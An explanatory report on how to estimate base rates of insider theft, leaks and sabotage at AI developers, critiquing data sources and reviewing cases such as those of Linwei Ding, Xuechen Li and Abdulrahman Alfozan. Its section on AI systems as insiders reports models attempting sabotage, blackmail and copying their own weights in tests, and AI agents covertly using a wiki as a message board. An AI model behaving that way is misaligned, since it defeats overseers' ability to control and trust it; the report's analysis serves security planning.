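# Base rates for insider theft, leaks and sabotage at AI developers

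## What to count, and per how many people

An insider incident occurs when someone an organisation has trusted with access deliberately does something unauthorised that harms the organisation or betrays that trust. The kinds that most concern technology companies are theft of confidential material, leaks and sabotage. A base rate is how often such acts happen in a workforce of a given size. A company that develops advanced AI can use it to decide how many people should have access to its most valuable assets and how much to spend on monitoring.

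The number is hard to obtain, first because the events are rare. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights (the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model) as of December 2025. Only a few companies have held such weights, and only for a few years, so the lack of confirmed thefts fits a low rate as well as it fits a rate of zero.

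Insiders also hide what they do. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) argues that organisations systematically underestimate insider activity because they treat a lack of evidence as proof that none is happening. Paul Martin, a former head of CPNI, the British government's protective security agency, thinks the best insiders may never be discovered.

The rarity of cases matters because the losses could be large. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, puts the commercial value of a model's weights at potentially billions of dollars. A 1% yearly chance of losing something worth $1 billion is an expected loss of $10 million a year, yet a company could face that risk for decades without seeing a case. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that even leading developers admit they cannot yet stop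 sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a state intelligence service.

### Insider, theft, leak, sabotage

An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's premises, systems or information: an employee, a contractor, or someone on the staff of a supplier or partner. *Defining Insider Threats*, from CISA, the US agency for cyber and infrastructure security, uses a broader definition that covers anyone who has or had access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. That adds former staff and people who merely know the company's plans. The narrower definition is easier to use because a company can list everyone who holds a badge or an account, but not everyone who knows its plans. It still covers an engineer who copies files in his last week and is found out a year later, because he had access when he acted.

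Theft means taking confidential material for one's own use or for a competitor or state. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, cites a Google employee whom prosecutors accused of taking AI trade secrets to start his own company in China. A jury has since convicted him.

A leak is the disclosure of confidential material to the press, the public or others not entitled to it. For example, an OpenAI employee who passes an internal document to a reporter has leaked it. OpenAI has reportedly used its own AI models to look for such employees (Asia Business Daily, *OpenAI Faces Internal Conflict Over Adult Content Feature*). US security officials use the word more narrowly, for deliberate disclosures of classified information to the media.

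Sabotage means deliberately damaging, altering or disrupting systems, data, equipment or work. The TrojAI report mentions press accounts of an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance who allegedly manipulated code to spoil a model's training.

The count should include failed attempts, because the insider has still betrayed trust. It should also include acts that an outsider paid for or directed, provided the insider knew what he was doing. A person who took the job to steal counts from the day he receives access, although Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders turned against their employer only after joining.

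### Accidents, stolen passwords and whistleblowing

Most official definitions of insider threat do not require intent. CISA includes employees who mistype an email address and send a sensitive document to a competitor, and those who ignore reminders to install security updates. The standard American handbook, the *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* by Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) at Carnegie Mellon University, also covers access that people misuse "either maliciously or unintentionally". That breadth suits an agency that must limit damage from any cause, but it does not suit an estimate of how many employees will turn against their employer, because carelessness is far more common than betrayal and requires different remedies.

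Stolen passwords raise a separate problem. When an outsider tricks an employee into revealing a password and logs in with it, the records show an authorised user, but no insider has deliberately done anything wrong. The frequency of such attacks depends on how many criminals attempt them and how good the company's login security is, so it is almost no evidence of how honest the staff are.

Published figures depend heavily on what counts as an insider incident. Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) draws on interviews with 8,750 IT and security practitioners at 354 organisations. Its sponsor, DTEX, sells insider-risk software. The report counts outsiders' use of stolen credentials as insider incidents. Negligence accounted for 53% of the incidents, malicious insiders for 27% and stolen credentials for 20%. The average organisation had 13.8 negligent incidents, 6.3 malicious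 ones and 5.3 credential thefts, so a reader who assumed that every incident was deliberate wrongdoing by staff would overstate such wrongdoing about fourfold.

Even the average of 6.3 malicious incidents per organisation is probably too high for other companies, because the survey covered only organisations that had already suffered at least one material insider event, and it counted any harmful, unethical or illegal use of data access as "malicious". The survey's figures also seem inconsistent, since 7,490 incidents across 354 organisations is about 21 each, while the three averages add up to 25.

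Headlines make it harder to separate negligence from malice. BetaNews' *Insider breaches hit 61 percent of enterprises* sounds like a finding about disloyal staff, but the 61% is the share of organisations that had file-related breaches caused by "negligent or malicious insiders" over two years.

Lawful whistleblowing is also excluded. An employee who reports a suspected violation to a regulator through a legally protected channel has given the material to someone entitled to receive it, so this is not a leak, although the company's security log may record it as an unauthorised disclosure. Disclosures to journalists are harder to classify, because the employee may believe that the public needs to know and the law may protect only some of them. The workable course is to count them as leaks unless a legal protection applies, and to list them in a separate column so that readers don't add them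 to thefts for foreign states and treat the total as one kind of danger.

### What insiders can reach, and who they are

Security researchers discuss model weights more than any other asset. RAND, an American research organisation, called them an AI company's crown jewels in its 2024 report on protecting them, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Access to them is also fairly easy to restrict, because a company can keep the files on a small number of servers.

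Research findings are much harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes techniques and know-how that exist at once in training code, internal documents, messages and people's memories. Some fit into a few sentences, and someone could reveal them in a casual conversation. Unlike stolen weights, which a thief can use straight away, a stolen training method requires computing power and skilled engineers, but the thief can apply it to every later model. The report adds that risk generally rises with the number of employees and contractors who work with a finding.

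The people who operate training runs can sabotage them. Delaney and colleagues list poisoning training data, corrupting training code and tampering with the tests that developers use to judge a model. They warn that such changes could compound over time and be hard to detect. Executive discussions are another target. US prosecutors have charged an OpenAI engineer with trying to record them, but there had been no conviction as of 14 October 2026, when Help Net Security published *OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly trying to eavesdrop on executive meetings* (2026).

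Some of the people with this access are not on the developer's payroll. CISA names contractors, vendors, custodians and repair staff among possible insiders. Cloud providers matter particularly to AI companies, which often run their models on the providers' machines. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 statement in which OpenAI said it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models outside OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Any Microsoft staff who could reach those weights were insiders too, and a count of OpenAI's employees would have missed them.

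An asset's access group is everyone who can reach it. The group may be small for model weights, but it may include most of the research staff for a widely used training technique. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers tell regulators, in a confidential annex, roughly how many employees and contractors have each level of access. Without such figures, an outsider has to guess the size of each group.

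### Incidents per 1,000 person-years

An incident count means little without the number of people who could have caused the incidents. The organisations Ponemon surveyed ranged from fewer than 500 staff to more than 75,000. Six malicious incidents a year would be 12 per 1,000 staff in a company of 500 and 0.08 per 1,000 in a company of 75,000.

The usual remedy is to divide by person-years. One person employed for one year contributes one person-year, and a contractor who stays six months contributes half of one. The base rate is then

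base rate = incidents ÷ person-years,

which is easier to read when multiplied by 1,000. The top and bottom of the fraction must describe the same people. If an analyst includes thefts by contractors but takes the headcount from a list of employees, the rate comes out too high. Groups need care as well: five colleagues who leave together with the same files are five insiders but one incident, and a rate should state which of the two it counts.

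From a rate one can calculate the chance of at least one incident, P, in a given workforce over a given period:

P = 1 − exp(−rate × people × years)

Here exp is the exponential function, and the product inside the brackets, without its minus sign, is the expected number of incidents. For example, a developer with 3,000 staff has 6,000 person-years of exposure over two years. At a rate of 0.2 incidents per 1,000 person-years, chosen only to show the arithmetic, the expected number of incidents is 0.0002 × 6,000 = 1.2. The chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−1.2), or about 70%.

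The exponential comes from multiplying together each person-year's probability of passing without an incident, which is 0.9998 at this rate. If people act independently, the probability that all 6,000 person-years pass without an incident is 0.9998^6,000, which is 0.30, the same as exp(−1.2). The remaining 70% is about 36% for exactly one incident and 34% for two or more. In real workforces people are not fully independent, since a round of dismissals can embitter many of them in the same month and colleagues sometimes act together.

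An access group of 100 people accumulates only 200 person-years over the same two years. At the same rate, the expected number of incidents falls to 0.04 and the chance of at least one to 3.9%, or about one in 25. This assumes that members of the group are as likely to offend as everyone else. If the rate covers every kind of theft, leak and sabotage, then 3.9% is the chance of at least one incident of any kind by a group member, and the chance that one of them takes the weights is lower.

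A rate of this kind counts new incidents per year, which is different from the number of insiders active at one moment. The link between them is the active time, which runs from an insider's first harmful act until the company discovers it or the insider loses access, whichever comes first. The hidden duration, the time from the first harmful act to its discovery, is longer than the active time when an insider leaves before anyone finds out. In a steady state,

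insiders active now = new incidents per year × average active time in years,

if each incident involves one person. The developer above expects 0.6 new incidents a year. If the active time averages six months, it has 0.3 active insiders at a typical moment; if the average is three years, it has 1.8. An engineer who copies files on his last afternoon is active for only a few hours, even if his hidden duration turns out to be a year, while a patient spy stays active for as long as he keeps both his access and his secret.

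Recorded incidents also differ from actual ones. Gardner and colleagues use a collection of more than 3,000 cases in which a court convicted the perpetrator or found him liable. That standard excludes false accusations, but it also misses employees whom a company quietly dismissed or whom nobody noticed. Estimating the actual rate therefore means dividing the rate of such cases by the detection share, the fraction of incidents that are discovered and recorded. A rate based on arrests or lawsuits also includes some people who will turn out to be innocent.

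### AI systems as insiders

Some researchers want to extend the idea of an insider to AI systems. Martin and Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and propose replacing "person" with "entity". They suggest that the features that distinguish human insiders, such as intent, outside influence, concealment and breadth of access, also help to describe AI systems. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue for extending the idea to models used in government. Such models have authorised access, and in experiments models have attempted sabotage, blackmail and copying their own weights. The researchers acknowledge that behaviour in contrived tests may not recur in real use, but still recommend adversarial testing and continuous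 monitoring. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already includes models among the insider threats that its signatories are asked to guard against.

Rates for people do not carry over to AI systems. The formula above assumes that 3,000 employees behave largely independently. Copies of one model share the same weights, so an instruction or a flaw that leads one copy astray may do the same to all of them. Copies can also act together. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that OpenAI's agents had been using the site as a message board. If 3,000 copies either all failed together or not at all, with the same expected 1.2 failures over two years, the chance of any failure would be 0.04% instead of 70%, but a failure would involve all 3,000 copies at once. A person-year also has no obvious equivalent for a program that a company can start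 a thousand times and shut down within hours. The base rates that follow therefore count only people.

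## Which data sources can support a rate

A base rate needs both a count of incidents and the person-years in which they occurred, and most published figures give at most one of these. It helps to check what a source counts as an incident, how cases get into it, whether anyone knows how many people could have caused them, and who paid for the work. Funding matters because companies that sell monitoring software pay for much of the research, and high numbers help sales. Their numbers may still be right, but this is a reason to read the definitions first.

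### Collections of court cases

Carnegie Mellon's handbook draws on the CERT Insider Threat Incident Corpus, a collection of more than 3,000 cases. CERT is a computer-security centre within the university's Software Engineering Institute, which the US government funds. CERT's researchers began gathering cases in 2001. Appendix D of *The CERT Guide to Insider Threats*, "Insider Threat Database Structure", gives an early count of more than 700 cases of sabotage, fraud, theft of intellectual property and espionage, all of which had ended with a guilty verdict in an American court.

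The rule for including cases has varied a little. The Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Threats Involving Supply Chain Risk* (2019) describes the corpus as detected cases that "by and large" led to criminal or civil action. The institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019), which covers about 1,100 insiders, also excludes dismissed or settled cases. Most of the remaining cases came from federal criminal courts.

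An act is therefore counted only if somebody notices it, the employer calls the police or sues, and the case ends with a public finding against the insider.

These filters reduce the number of cases and also distort the mix of case types. Cappelli, Moore and Shaw (2006), in *A Risk Mitigation Model*, broke down 116 early cases into 54 of sabotage, 44 of fraud and 40 of theft of intellectual property. The figures add up to 138, so some cases presumably fall under more than one heading. Fraud, which here means obtaining property or services by deception, is more of a problem for banks than for AI developers. Leaks to the press have no separate heading. Sabotage is probably overrepresented in the corpus, because people quickly notice a deleted database but may not notice that a file was copied.

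The bigger difficulty in calculating a rate is the missing denominator. The cases come from the whole American economy, so the population at risk is everyone who works in it, roughly 150 million people. Over 20 years, that is 3 billion person-years, and 3,000 incidents give a rate of 0.001 per 1,000 person-years. At that rate, a developer with 3,000 staff would average more than 300 years between incidents. This figure is at most a lower bound and is unsuitable for planning, because the researchers did not try to find every case in the country, and most of those 150 million people have no access to anything a foreign state or a competitor would want.

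The corpus is more useful for describing how incidents happen. Of the roughly 1,100 insiders in the analysis of motive and collusion, 683 acted alone as far as the records show, while 238 (21%) worked with at least one outsider and 128 (11.5%) with at least one other insider. In the supply-chain analysis, 20% of insiders belonged to a trusted business partner, such as a contractor, rather than to the victim's own staff. An analyst with a rate from another source can use shares like these to break it down by type of incident.

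Some of the shares reflect what court records include as much as how insiders behaved. The researchers recorded signs of disgruntlement in only 51 of the insiders, or 4.6%. The true share is probably higher, because prosecutors need to prove what a defendant did and have little reason to describe his mood at work.

A second dataset, the "CERT dataset", has a confusingly similar name. Jurisic and Tomicic (2026) describe it as the most widely used benchmark for software that tries to detect insiders. The Software Engineering Institute and a company called ExactData generated synthetic data for it because real records of employees' activity are scarce and private. Its designers chose how many malicious users to include, so the proportion of them is not evidence about real workforces.

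### Surveys of companies

Surveys could in principle capture incidents that never come to court, because a company can tell an interviewer in confidence about an employee it quietly dismissed. The best-known series is Ponemon Institute's. For its *Cost of Insider Threats* (2020), researchers interviewed 964 practitioners at 204 organisations and recorded 4,716 incidents over 12 months. Careless staff caused 2,962 of them, malicious insiders 1,105 and outsiders with stolen credentials 649. The sponsors were IBM and ObserveIT, which sold employee-monitoring software.

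The study's figures imply about 0.34 malicious incidents per 1,000 person-years, which looks like a plausible base rate but depends on assumed company sizes. The 1,105 malicious incidents come to 5.4 per organisation. Taking the midpoint of each size band in the study, and guessing 100,000 for the largest companies, gives an average of about 16,000 staff.

One reason to distrust it is that the same data can give a very different rate. If every organisation had the average 5.4 incidents, calculating a rate for each and averaging those rates would give nearly 5 per 1,000, about 14 times as high, because the small companies' high rates pull up the average. Incidents barely rose with headcount in this sample; if they had risen in proportion to it, the choice of method would matter less. The organisations ranged from under 500 staff to over 75,000, yet none reported more than 45 incidents of all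 kinds, and in the Ponemon Institute's regression, size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. The reported counts may reflect how many cases a security team can handle in a year as much as how many occur.

The entry rule is a bigger problem. As in the 2026 edition, Ponemon admitted only organisations that had already had an incident. If 1,000 companies with 1,000 staff each had a true rate of 0.2 incidents per 1,000 person-years, they would have about 200 incidents in one year, spread over about 181 companies. A survey of only those 181 would give 1.1 incidents per 1,000 staff, more than five times the true rate. If the true rate were a hundred times lower, at 0.002, only about two companies would qualify, and the survey would give almost the same result, 1.0.

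The example exaggerates the effect on Ponemon's malicious incidents, because a company could also qualify for the study through a careless mistake, and most large companies have had one. Nobody can calculate the size of the exaggeration without knowing how many companies had no incident and were therefore not included. Ponemon Institute warns against drawing statistical inferences or calculating confidence intervals from the sample, which it chose by judgement and believes leans towards companies with mature security programmes.

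A survey that also questions unaffected companies avoids this trap. For years CERT, the US Secret Service and *CSO* magazine asked American organisations whether they had experienced an insider incident. In the Software Engineering Institute's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022), the share that had done so ranges from 34% to 55% across the surveys of 2004 to 2018. A share of organisations is still not a rate per person, but it can be converted by reversing the formula for the chance of at least one incident:

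expected incidents per organisation = −ln(1 − share affected)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. At a share of 45%, the average organisation has 0.6 incidents a year. If it employs 500 people, the rate is 1.2 per 1,000 person-years, and if it employs 5,000, the rate is 0.12. A tenfold error in the assumed headcount therefore causes a tenfold error in the rate, even if the survey is perfect. The conversion also assumes that incidents occur independently across organisations of similar size, which is not true in practice.

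The claim that one employee in 50 is a malicious insider has circulated since 2016 and comes from Imperva, a company that sells data-security products. BetaNews' *One in 50 employees could be a malicious insider* reported Imperva's findings that 36% of surveyed companies had suffered an incident involving malicious insiders in the past year and that one employee in every 50 "is considered to be a malicious insider". The wording suggests an opinion rather than a count of people caught doing something. The article gives no sample size, no period for the one-in-50 figure and no test of malice. It also includes people who "meant to do no harm" among the malicious.

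The two findings are also hard to reconcile. If 36% of companies had an incident, the average company had about 0.45 incidents. For a company with 1,000 staff, that is 0.45 per 1,000 person-years, whereas one in 50 is 20 per 1,000. The numbers would agree if the typical company in the survey had about 22 employees, or if companies failed to notice nearly all of their malicious insiders. "One in 50" could also mean the share of people who would misbehave at some point in their careers, but then it is not a yearly rate. The one-in-50 figure should not be used as a base rate. A planner who used it would expect 60 malicious insiders in a staff of 3,000.

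### Breach reports and official statistics

Verizon publishes a yearly analysis of data breaches worldwide. Its latest edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Insiders were involved in 12% of them, down from 18% in the previous edition, according to SpyCloud's *Top takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026).

Much of that 12% comes from carelessness. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* attributes 8% of breaches to miscellaneous errors, such as sending data to the wrong person, and only 3% to "privilege misuse", its category for people who abuse their legitimate access. Privilege misuse is Verizon's closest measure of deliberate wrongdoing by insiders. Its share was 7% in the 2025 edition and 8% in the 2024 edition.

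A reader might conclude that insiders are becoming more honest. But these are shares of all breaches, so they fall whenever outside attackers become busier or Verizon obtains data on more of their attacks. The 2025 edition covered 12,195 breaches, as ASIS International (2025), an association of security professionals, reported. Applying the percentages to the totals gives approximate counts:

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
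|---|---|---|
| Confirmed breaches | 12,195 | over 22,000 |
| Insiders involved | 18%, about 2,200 | 12%, about 2,600 |
| Privilege misuse | 7%, about 850 | 3%, about 660 |

The share of breaches in Verizon's data involving insiders fell by a third, while the number of such breaches rose. The share involving privilege misuse fell by more than half, but the number fell by less than a quarter. Neither change is evidence of a trend in employee behaviour, because nobody knows how many people worked at the organisations in the data.

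The same weakness helps explain why published shares disagree so widely. The Software Engineering Institute's podcast description *Getting the Most Out of Your Insider Risk Data with IIDES* (2025) puts insider incidents at around 35% of data breaches, about twice Verizon's figure for 2025 and three times its figure for 2026. All three percentages could come from the same number of dishonest employees if the mix of outside attacks differed.

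Verizon's definition of a breach also fits AI developers poorly. ASIS International reports that Verizon defines a breach as an incident with confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party. This excludes sabotage that discloses no data, such as corrupting a training run, and attempted theft, such as when guards stop an employee leaving with a hard drive full of company data.

Two official sources come closer to providing a usable denominator. The British government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey samples businesses and charities whether or not they have had an incident, and it records their size, so an analyst can apply the conversion formula to each size band separately. However, its question about staff who access files without authorisation includes accidental access, so the result would be an upper limit on deliberate snooping among the incidents that companies noticed. Most British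 businesses are also very small, so a percentage for all of them describes shops and building firms much better than it describes a research laboratory.

Australian law requires many organisations to notify the privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, of data breaches that are likely to cause serious harm. The regulator counts breaches by rogue employees separately, so the count excludes accidental breaches. One could calculate a rate by dividing this count by total employment at the organisations the law covers, which excludes many small businesses. The rate would cover only breaches of personal information, so it would miss a researcher who copied model weights unless they also took people's personal details.

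### Prosecutions and approaches by foreign agents

Legal records give a stricter account of who did what. American prosecutors can charge people with stealing trade secrets, and the owner can sue in federal court. Prosecutions, sentences and civil suits partly overlap, so adding them together would count some thefts twice. Sentences also come years after the act, when the company may have several times as many staff. Civil filings need the most sorting, because a single theft can lead to a suit against an employee, his new employer and several colleagues, while other suits are disputes between companies over a failed partnership and involve no insider.

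The security analyst Michael Robinson spent 14 months collecting more than 1,000 insider cases from legal filings, according to OffSeq's *Inside the Data on Insider Threats*. His collection, like CERT's, can show how insiders operate, but it cannot support a rate because the cases do not come from a defined workforce.

Court records do usually identify the employer, however, so an analyst can start with a group of companies whose headcounts are public, search for every case at those companies over a fixed period, and divide the number of cases by the companies' combined person-years. The analyst has to choose the companies before looking at the cases, because picking companies on the basis of thefts reported in the news would repeat Ponemon's mistake. The resulting rate will still understate the rate of all incidents, but its case count and headcount will cover the same companies and period.

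Figures on investigations are further removed from proven acts. In Air University's *Agency protects DoD classified work from adversaries*, an official named Redding said the FBI opened a new espionage case every 12 hours on average, or about 730 a year. An open case reflects only a suspicion, and its target may be a foreign officer who never worked at an American company.

Redding works for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees companies cleared for classified work. DCSA received more than 22,000 reports of suspicious contacts in fiscal year 2025 and identified roughly 2,900 incidents in which foreign entities sought sensitive information or technology, according to ExecutiveGov's *DCSA Report Examines Foreign Attempts to Access US Tech* (2026). These figures describe foreign spying but are easy to mistake for a count of insiders.

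Nearly all of the conduct described in these reports is by outsiders. The most common method, at 28% of incidents, was approaching experts, often to request consultations or peer reviews or to invite them to conferences. Email was the most frequent channel, at 30%, followed by academic résumés at 15% and web forms at 14%. DCSA (2026) had found in its previous report that submitting résumés was the most common method, and Mondaq's *Defense Counterintelligence And Security Agency Report Reveals Threats To U.S. Cleared Industry* (2026) describes the move from résumés to experts as a main change between the editions.

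DCSA's count of suspicious contacts depends on staff reporting them, so it can be high because staff are vigilant or low because they say nothing. If a scientist receives a suspicious invitation to review a paper on her classified specialty and tells her security officer, the count goes up by one, although she has done what her employer wanted. A colleague who accepts a similar invitation and sends restricted drawings has committed an insider theft, but he is very unlikely to report the contact.

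The totals also depend on reporting habits and on how strictly officials filter the reports. In August 2025, DCSA's director, David Cattler, cited more than 32,000 reports in the previous year, 3,000 to 4,000 of them serious (ALXnow, *Federal security chief warns of rising threats at Alexandria conference*, 2025). Redding cited 30,000 contacts and 4,000 or 5,000 credible reports. Between Cattler's figure and the latest one, the number of contact reports fell by almost a third, while the number that officials took seriously fell much less, if at all. A change in what people report would explain this just as well as a change in foreign interest.

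To estimate the number of insider incidents from the number of approaches, an analyst would need to know what share of approaches succeed. If CERT's cases are representative, that estimate would still omit most insiders, because outsiders had recruited or induced the insider in only 157 of the roughly 1,100 cases (14%). The DCSA figures are better evidence of how much temptation a workforce faces. A developer whose researchers receive many such approaches has reason to adjust a rate upwards, but can't tell from these figures by how much.

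DCSA also records security violations at the companies it oversees. GAO (2026), the auditor that works for Congress, put the number at 815 in the 2025 fiscal year. This count has a better denominator, because ALXnow puts the number of facilities at 13,000, or about 16 for every violation. But the count measures carelessness far more than deliberate wrongdoing. A violation is any failure to follow the rules that could reasonably expose classified information, whatever the intent. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight* (2026), nearly 60% were "data spills", which typically means that someone put classified material on a system not approved for it.

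| Source | What counts as an incident | How cases enter | Is the population at risk known? | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT corpus | Deliberate fraud, sabotage, theft or misuse | Detection, then usually legal action | No | US government |
| Ponemon Institute | Carelessness, malice and stolen credentials, listed separately | Interviews at organisations that had an incident | Size bands only, and no unaffected organisations | Security companies |
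| US cybercrime surveys | Any insider incident the organisation reports | Answers from affected and unaffected organisations | Only if headcounts are available | A magazine, government bodies and CERT |
| Imperva's "one in 50" | No stated test | Apparently opinion | No | Imperva |
| Verizon | Confirmed disclosure of data; misuse listed separately | Breaches that reach Verizon | No | Verizon |
| UK breaches survey | Unauthorised access by staff, including accidents | Sample of businesses and charities | Yes, by size band | UK government |
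| Australian notifications | Breaches of personal information by rogue employees | Legal duty to notify | Roughly, from employment figures | Australian government |
| US court records | Alleged or proven theft of trade secrets | Prosecution or lawsuit | Yes, if the analyst first picks companies with known headcounts | Courts and litigants |
| DCSA contact reports | Approaches by outsiders | Reports from staff of cleared companies | Facilities, but the acts are not insiders' | US government |
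| Security violations in GAO's count | Breaches of security rules, mostly data spills | DCSA's records | Facilities | US government |

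## Incidents on record at AI developers

The list below covers insider incidents at companies that train their own large AI models. It includes only acts that are described in a court document, a company statement or a major news report and that took place at least partly between January 2023 and November 2026. Some of these acts are unproven, so the last column matters as much as the others.

| Company | Date of act | Act | Asset | How it came to light | Legal status |
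|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | May 2022 to December 2023 | Linwei Ding copied confidential files | AI chip designs and supercomputer software | Google heard that he had presented a Chinese start-up as its chief executive | Convicted of trade-secret theft; appeals under way |
| Mistral | January 2024 | A customer's employee posted a model online | Compressed weights of an older model | The file appeared on a public website | Alleged by the company |
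| OpenAI | Reported in April 2024 | Two researchers allegedly leaked information | Internal information | Not public | Alleged; both dismissed, and one disputes the account |
| ByteDance | 2024 | An intern allegedly interfered with training | Training runs | Not public | Alleged; dismissed and sued |
| xAI | May 2025 | Someone changed the standing instructions of the chatbot Grok without permission | System prompt | Users noticed strange replies | Alleged by the company; nobody named |
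| xAI | July 2025 | Xuechen Li allegedly copied files before leaving | Confidential technical files | xAI reviewed its security logs | Sued; admitted, according to xAI |
| xAI | 2025 | A second departing engineer allegedly copied source code | Source code | xAI's court complaint | Alleged |
| Anthropic | April 2026 | Outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview, reportedly with help from a contractor's worker | Use of a restricted model | Press reports | Alleged |
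| OpenAI | September 2026 | Abdulrahman Alfozan allegedly hid a recorder in a conference room | Executives' conversations | Staff found the device | Charged; pleaded not guilty |

### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to develop software for the data centres where it trains AI models. The US Department of Justice says he began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued until 2 May 2023. According to the indictment, he pasted the contents of files into the Notes application on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

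About a month after the first upload, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was setting up his own company in China, Zhisuan, and acting as its chief executive while still employed at Google. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* says he told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. The start-up investor MiraclePlus took a 7% stake in Zhisuan.

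Google had controls that might have caught Ding earlier. According to the US Department of Justice, it monitored and logged certain data transfers and kept logs of files that employees sent to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox, but these controls did not stop his uploads in 2022 and 2023. The indictment says Google noticed another upload in early December 2023, but Ding told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted the material. Less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer.

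Google learned about the rest from outside the company. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* reports that at the end of 2023 Google found out that Ding had presented as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. Its security staff then found surveillance footage of another employee scanning Ding's badge on 4, 6 and 8 December, while Ding was in China. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said this was an intern whom Ding had asked to make it look as if he was in the office. Ding's activity stayed hidden for about 19 months, from the first upload to the end of December 2023.

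Accounts differ on how much the former Google engineer took. The first indictment listed more than 500 files, and the second, which the US Department of Justice announced in February 2025, listed more than 1,000. The evidence at trial covered more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), citing Reuters, gives about 14,000 pages in total, of which 105 contained trade secrets. The case counts as one incident in a base rate, whichever figure is right, so the number of people who had access matters more. His lawyers argued at trial that a wide range of Google's employees and contractors could read many of the documents. The jury convicted him anyway, but if the lawyers were right about this, very many people had access to some of Google's AI secrets.

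The jury found Ding guilty on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on 20 August because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but the theft counts stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* notes that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low.

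Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, published on 19 October 2026. Two days later, AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported that the Justice Department was appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts. Ding can be included in a count of thefts because the conviction stands, but he should be left out of a count of thefts for foreign states unless the government wins its appeal.

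### Xuechen Li at xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. Its complaint says that Li, who had worked on Grok, copied confidential files to a personal device on 25 July, shortly before he resigned to take a job at OpenAI. He had recently sold about $7 million of xAI stock. The company says it found the copying on 11 August while reviewing logs from its security software, a hidden duration of a little over two weeks.

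According to the complaint, Li met xAI's lawyers on 14 August and admitted, partly in a handwritten document, that he had taken files and tried to conceal it. The reported admission makes the case against him stronger than an accusation alone would, but the account comes from the company suing him and is not a court finding. In early September 2025 the judge, Rita Lin, temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Such an order preserves the status quo while a case proceeds and does not decide whether he is liable.

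xAI sued OpenAI itself later that September. It accused its rival of hiring xAI's staff to obtain trade secrets, and accused a second departing engineer of copying source code. In February 2026 Judge Lin dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to file an amended one. Her objection was that xAI had described wrongdoing by former employees without alleging facts to show that OpenAI had encouraged it or used the material. The ruling therefore says little about whether the two engineers took anything, and the allegation against the second engineer remains unproved.

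### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Alfozan joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. On 30 September 2026, staff found a small audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port behind the television in a conference room. Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says OpenAI concluded that someone had installed the recorder around 28 September.

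The evidence that Alfozan planted the recording device is circumstantial. The room had no camera in late September, though other cameras recorded him nearby. OpenAI then installed one, which allegedly filmed him checking behind the television in early October. The Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged* also describes searches for the rooms where company leaders met, and questions to a chatbot about building a recorder and encrypting its memory card, from an account associated with his wife. On 5 October security staff found a bag containing his wallet, his ID and a second recording device, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026).

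The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. Prosecutors charged him with a single offence, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. They did not charge him with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign state. ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段* reported that he pleaded not guilty on 6 November.

The early publicity nevertheless suggested espionage. The Justice Department's announcement quoted the Director of National Intelligence on "foreign threats". CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reported prosecutors' claims that Alfozan had been in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official had bought plane tickets for Alfozan's wife and son. Alfozan's lawyer replied that the official was a relative by marriage and that the wife had left because of a visa problem.

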